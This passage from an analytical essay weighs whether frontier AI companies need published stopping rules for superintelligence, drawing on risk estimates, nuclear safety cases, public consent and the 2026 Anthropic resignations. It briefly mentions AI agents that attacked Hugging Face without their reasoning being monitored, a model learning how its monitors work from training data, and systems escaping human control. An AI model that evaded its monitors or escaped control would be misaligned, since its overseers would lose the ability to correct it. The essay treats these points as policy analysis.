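A gradual approach also has to be slow enough in calendar time for governments to keep up. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and governments do not work twice as fast in response. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Christiano had long expected AI to advance relatively gradually and turn out safe, which makes his change of mind significant. According to Semafor,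 he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Sceptics can point to false alarms. The writer Cal Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That is a good reason to discount one insider's confidence, but it has less bearing on METR's estimate, which did not depend on one person's word.

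### What delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. If he is right about what AI can do, a delay would mean that more people die of diseases it could have cured.

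A rough calculation shows when the harm from delay outweighs the risk of going ahead. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million avoidable deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 60 million ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points.

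Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should therefore not delay for this reason, because even removing all of it would fall short of the 0.7 points needed to justify a year's delay. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay is justified if it would remove more than about one-fourteenth of that risk. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By this calculation, that claim matters more than his hopes for medicine, provided that much of the risk he has in mind is extinction.

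The calculation is crude, and its simplifications favour both sides. It leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse, and other disasters that AI might prevent in the meantime. It also assumes that developers would use the year well. But its generous assumption about deaths favours speed, since no system could save everyone in its first year. People, including doctors and scientists, could also keep using today's models during a pause.

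### AI as a normal technology

Some people reject the question itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is like electricity or the internet, a hugely important tool that people can keep under control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the slower work of building products, and the even slower process of organisations changing how they work. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

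They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. They think a very capable system becomes dangerous mainly if people give it power, and that people normally demand evidence of reliability in small matters before trusting a system with large ones. They favour protections familiar from other fields, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each system only the access it needs. A company that followed this advice would have little need for a superintelligence plan.

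On this argument, continued scaling is safe only if organisations are as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Evidence from outside the AI companies supports their expectation fairly well, since software teams still ship products only moderately faster with AI. The evidence is less favourable inside the AI companies, which hand work over to AI fastest and where a superintelligent system would first exist. Anthropic already lets Claude lead a good part of its research, and OpenAI was not monitoring the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

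AI companies can't easily use this defence, because they reject its main premise. A company that tells the public to expect superintelligence cannot also excuse its lack of a plan by calling superintelligence a confused idea.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic has always focused too much on distant disasters and too little on harm from current models, which criminals have used for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it does not weaken the case for a stopping rule, since a company could deal with fraud and still need one.

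### How a nuclear operator has to show safety

Amodei wrote in November that AI's dangers are not like "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and that people can make them very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In the nuclear industry, when there is a disagreement like this, the operator has to prove its case before it can turn on the reactor.

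In Britain, a company must produce a safety case before it builds a nuclear reactor and again before it starts the reactor up. In it, the company lists what could go wrong, from a burst pipe to an earthquake, explains which protections would deal with each fault, and estimates how often they would all fail. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be at most 1 in 100,000 a year at a new site. Below 1 in 10 million a year, its inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements, but the company must still make any improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

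Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, or roughly 1% a year. That is a thousand times the British limit, for an outcome vastly worse than 100 deaths. His figure is a personal judgement about the whole industry, while the regulator's applies to one site and rests on engineering calculations, but no plausible correction for these differences would close a gap that large.

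A nuclear operator can make such calculations because physicists understand the reaction and engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody can make them for an alignment method, so requiring the nuclear standard now would ban superintelligence until the science improved. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that, but people who think the risk is small would call the standard impossible to meet. Strict licensing also does harm. If it keeps a coal plant running in place of a reactor, the smoke will probably kill more people than the reactor would have.

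The early history of nuclear reactors offers some support to both sides. In 1954 American researchers deliberately destroyed a small reactor called BORAX-I to learn how a runaway reaction behaves. They learned a great deal from a real system, as defenders of scaling recommend. But the explosion was larger than they had predicted, and it did little harm because they had built the reactor in the Idaho desert. AI developers don't have comparable isolation, because a model that is good at hacking can reach the rest of the world through any connection they overlook.

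Developers could take on some of the burden of proof without meeting the nuclear standard. OpenAI has proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run. If someone outside the company could reject that documentation, a developer would at least face a consequence for making a weak case.

### Secret plans and the public's consent

A company could have a good plan and keep it secret. Z.ai has said it has an unpublished strategy, and others may too. Publishing a sound plan would not by itself make anyone safer, and publishing some parts could do harm. Details of how a company detects intruders could help a thief. A model might learn how its monitors work if a description of them ended up in its training data. A company also has commercial reasons to hide its research methods and how close it thinks it is to automated research, and in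 the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such information can make a race more dangerous.

These reasons justify withholding technical details, but not most of a stopping rule. A rival gains little from learning who can order a halt, how much risk the company accepts or what happens if the method fails. Under British nuclear regulation, companies that submit a new reactor design for assessment similarly publish their safety documents for comment with sensitive passages removed, while inspectors read the full versions. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could play the inspectors' role by confirming that a plan exists and makes sense, though they have no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

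The public has a claim to judge that risk because no one can opt out of a superintelligent system that escapes control, whereas a person can decline to fly. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* quotes Bengio's complaint that humanity has become a guinea pig. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. Investors who found that unacceptable could decline to buy shares, but everyone else was exposed to the risk without being given a choice.

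Asking eight billion people for individual consent is impossible, and no society asks for everyone's consent before building a power station. Elected governments usually decide on the public's behalf, after holding hearings and reviewing the evidence. Karpf makes this point against Amodei's first essay, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. If a company publishes no plan, voters and legislators have little to judge.

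In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. In a poll of American adults released with the statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute was campaigning for the ban, and answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. The statement does not specify who would measure consensus or enforce the ban. Still, the wish for a say extends well beyond AI researchers. Teachers' and actors' unions and groups of Christian leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI.

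### The resignations and statements of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In posts reported by Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He denied that such warnings were marketing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

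Neither company commented at first. Then Amodei said, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and published his first essay on pacing. The blogger concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. They did disagree about what the facts imply, since Amodei thinks a careful company should keep building, but more slowly. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not told the public what to do. Coxon's posts did have this gap, but pointing it out does not rebut his charge. In November, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

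Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to Coxon, adding that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios cites similar figures from other prominent people, with 10–20% from Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. None of them can derive such a number from data, and agreement among people who read the same arguments adds little. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan is better evidence, because he is in a position to know. Defending the company's present conduct, he rated the risk from current models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, and said he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. These views are consistent, and they mean that Anthropic will need a plan later, perhaps in only a year or two.

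On 8 October, Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to work that makes the next model easier to ship. Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue his own research. As an alternative, his nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Critics doubt that LawZero can catch up with the companies in time.

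Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Christiano acted on such reasons when he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. If everyone who worried about safety left, their replacements would probably worry less. But staying can become an excuse. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton took a third course, leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR, whose evaluators can now see some of what employees see without depending on an AI company for their salary.

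*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the last of the autumn's disputes, came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also says that Anthropic uses safety branding to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories ranged from Soares to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organiser, the Center for AI Safety, also accused Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

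Anthropic does warn about self-improving AI while working towards it, and it did drop its promise to pause. But it announced that change and published its reasons, so the charge that it acted "quietly" is unfair. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge because the three-sentence statement gives no examples. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that careful development could succeed commercially, and that it remained "true to our vision". This reply defended the company's aims in general terms but did not explain how Anthropic would control the systems it warns about.

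The statement's conclusion can also be true even if Anthropic is no worse than its rivals, none of which scored higher for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. They could believe this without thinking Anthropic is the most careless, because if it is ahead, it may be the first to build a system that it cannot control.
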